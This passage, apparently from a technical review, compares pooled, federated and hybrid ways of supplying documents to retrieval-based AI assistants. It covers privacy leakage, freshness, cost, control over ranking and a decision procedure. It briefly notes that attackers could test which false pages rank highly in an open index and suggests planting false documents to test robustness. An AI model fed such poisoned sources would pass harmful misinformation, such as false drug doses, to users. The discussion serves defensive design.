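Leaving documents with their owners doesn't make them fully private either, since the aggregator sees the passages it receives. Even sending vectors leaks some information. In a test by Peng and colleagues on KILT-NQ, an insider could reconstruct 11% of the retrieved texts and 5.4% of the questions from their vectors. On PubMedQA, whose texts are much longer, the figures were 0.2% and zero.

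### Freshness, cost and control

If the medicines register lowers a dose at 9 a.m. and a pool copies the register's pages at midnight, the assistant reports the old dose for 15 hours. A search of the register itself would return the new dose straight away. But the administrator of a pool can list every page that nobody has revised for two years, while an aggregator can't see how much of a handbook its operator has left out of date. None of the tests above measured freshness, so its effect on accuracy is unclear.

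Pooling takes more work to set up. If the sources use different embedding models, the administrator has to embed every document again and rebuild the index. HVMap, a translation method from Lim and colleagues, avoids this, and in the best case its setup took 0.3% as long as that of the methods they compared it with.

Cleaning a very large pool also takes a lot of computing time and memory. Shao and colleagues built a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and estimated that removing its duplicates would take 933 processor-hours and 1.5 terabytes of memory. They instead removed duplicates from the 1,000 passages retrieved for each question. An aggregator of separate sources could do the same if the operators returned enough passages, so removing duplicates this way doesn't require pooling the data.

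Answering a question from separate sources takes longer than answering it from pooled data, mainly because of reranking. Sending the documents uses little bandwidth. When Dhasade and colleagues queried ten sources on academic questions, the retrieved documents came to only about a third of a megabyte per question.

Leaving documents with their owners gives them control over the documents but not over the final ranking, so the aggregator can still put a partner's passages first. The peer-to-peer system of Neague and colleagues comes closer to sharing control over ranking, because each participant ranks the results of its own searches. It also recovered after half of the peers crashed at once. But without a central index, it can't guarantee that a search will find a document that exists.

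### Middle courses

Some arrangements combine features of both. A pooled index can keep source labels, so that the administrator can limit, score or remove each source separately. Shao and colleagues did something similar with a collection covering eight domains, including books, code and biomedical articles. They indexed it in separate parts, searched each part and merged the results, so they could leave out a whole domain without rebuilding the index. The administrator of a labelled pool could remove source F, which publishes false doses, just as quickly. But the owners would still have to hand over their documents and trust the administrator.

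A *shared open web index* reduces the administrator's power over ranking. Shao and colleagues published their passages, vectors and index, so anyone can build a search service on them and rank the results differently. But the general web pages in the index come from snapshots between 2019 and 2023, and someone would have to pay for regular updates. Attackers can also download an open index and test which false pages would rank highly.

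A consortium with closed membership can check documents before sharing them. *TrustRAG* (2026) describes one such design, D-RAG by Andersen, Avalos, Dagher and Long, in which experts in each field validate data before it enters a shared database. This review could stop many errors from reaching users, but it would suit treatment guidelines better than reports of drug shortages, which may be out of date before the experts finish.

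Owners who can share a few passages but not whole collections can use a central ranker. Addison and colleagues built one that runs on protected hardware, as did Stripelis and colleagues. Each owner searches its own documents, using its own embedding model if it prefers, and the ranker compares the text of the results. The ranker can rank only what the owners send, so it also needs reliability estimates. Addison and colleagues mention weighting owners by credibility as a possible extension but didn't test it.

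### A decision procedure

Palanisamy and colleagues offer a flowchart that chooses an architecture according to where the data must stay, how good the network connection is, how much computing power is available and whether organisations need to collaborate. When the sources have independent owners, trust matters too. A short procedure could have five steps:

1. Divide the documents by type, such as patient records and published guidelines, and decide on each type separately.
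2. Find out whether the owners are allowed to hand over copies and willing to do so. If not, leave the documents where they are and use a central ranker.
3. Find out whether owners and users would accept one administrator for both the documents and the ranking. If not, use separate sources or a shared index that several services can rank.
4. Compare how often the documents change with how often a pool could update them. If an outdated copy could cause harm, query the owner directly.
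5. If both arrangements are still possible, test them on the same questions with the same reranker and reliability scoring, and include some planted false documents.

The test in step 5 needs to be fairly large. With 500 questions and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error of the difference between the arrangements can be as high as 2.9 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be chance. If the test shows no clear difference, a labelled pool is the better default, because the administrator can inspect it.

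For a hospital group, the choice would depend on the type of document. Patient records should stay in each hospital, with a central ranker on protected hardware for questions that need those records. The group could pool its treatment guidelines and drug information, keep source labels, and have its pharmacists correct mistakes. For dose limits, the assistant should query the medicines register directly.

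**A public search assistant** can't query millions of websites for every question, and most site owners already let search engines copy their pages. A labelled pool is therefore the practical choice, with live fetching for pages that change often. The assistant should score each site separately for each topic. The main drawback is the search company's power over ranking. A shared open index would let others offer competing rankings, and outside researchers could test whether the company favours its partners.

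**A market of paid data services** would probably fail at step 2, because a seller who hands over a full copy has little left to sell. The aggregator should use a central ranker, count each verified owner once and audit a random sample of searches. It shouldn't sell its own data, because it would then profit from ranking competitors lower. If one service supplies most of the answers on a high-risk subject, the aggregator could offer to pay more for a full copy that it can inspect but not resell.
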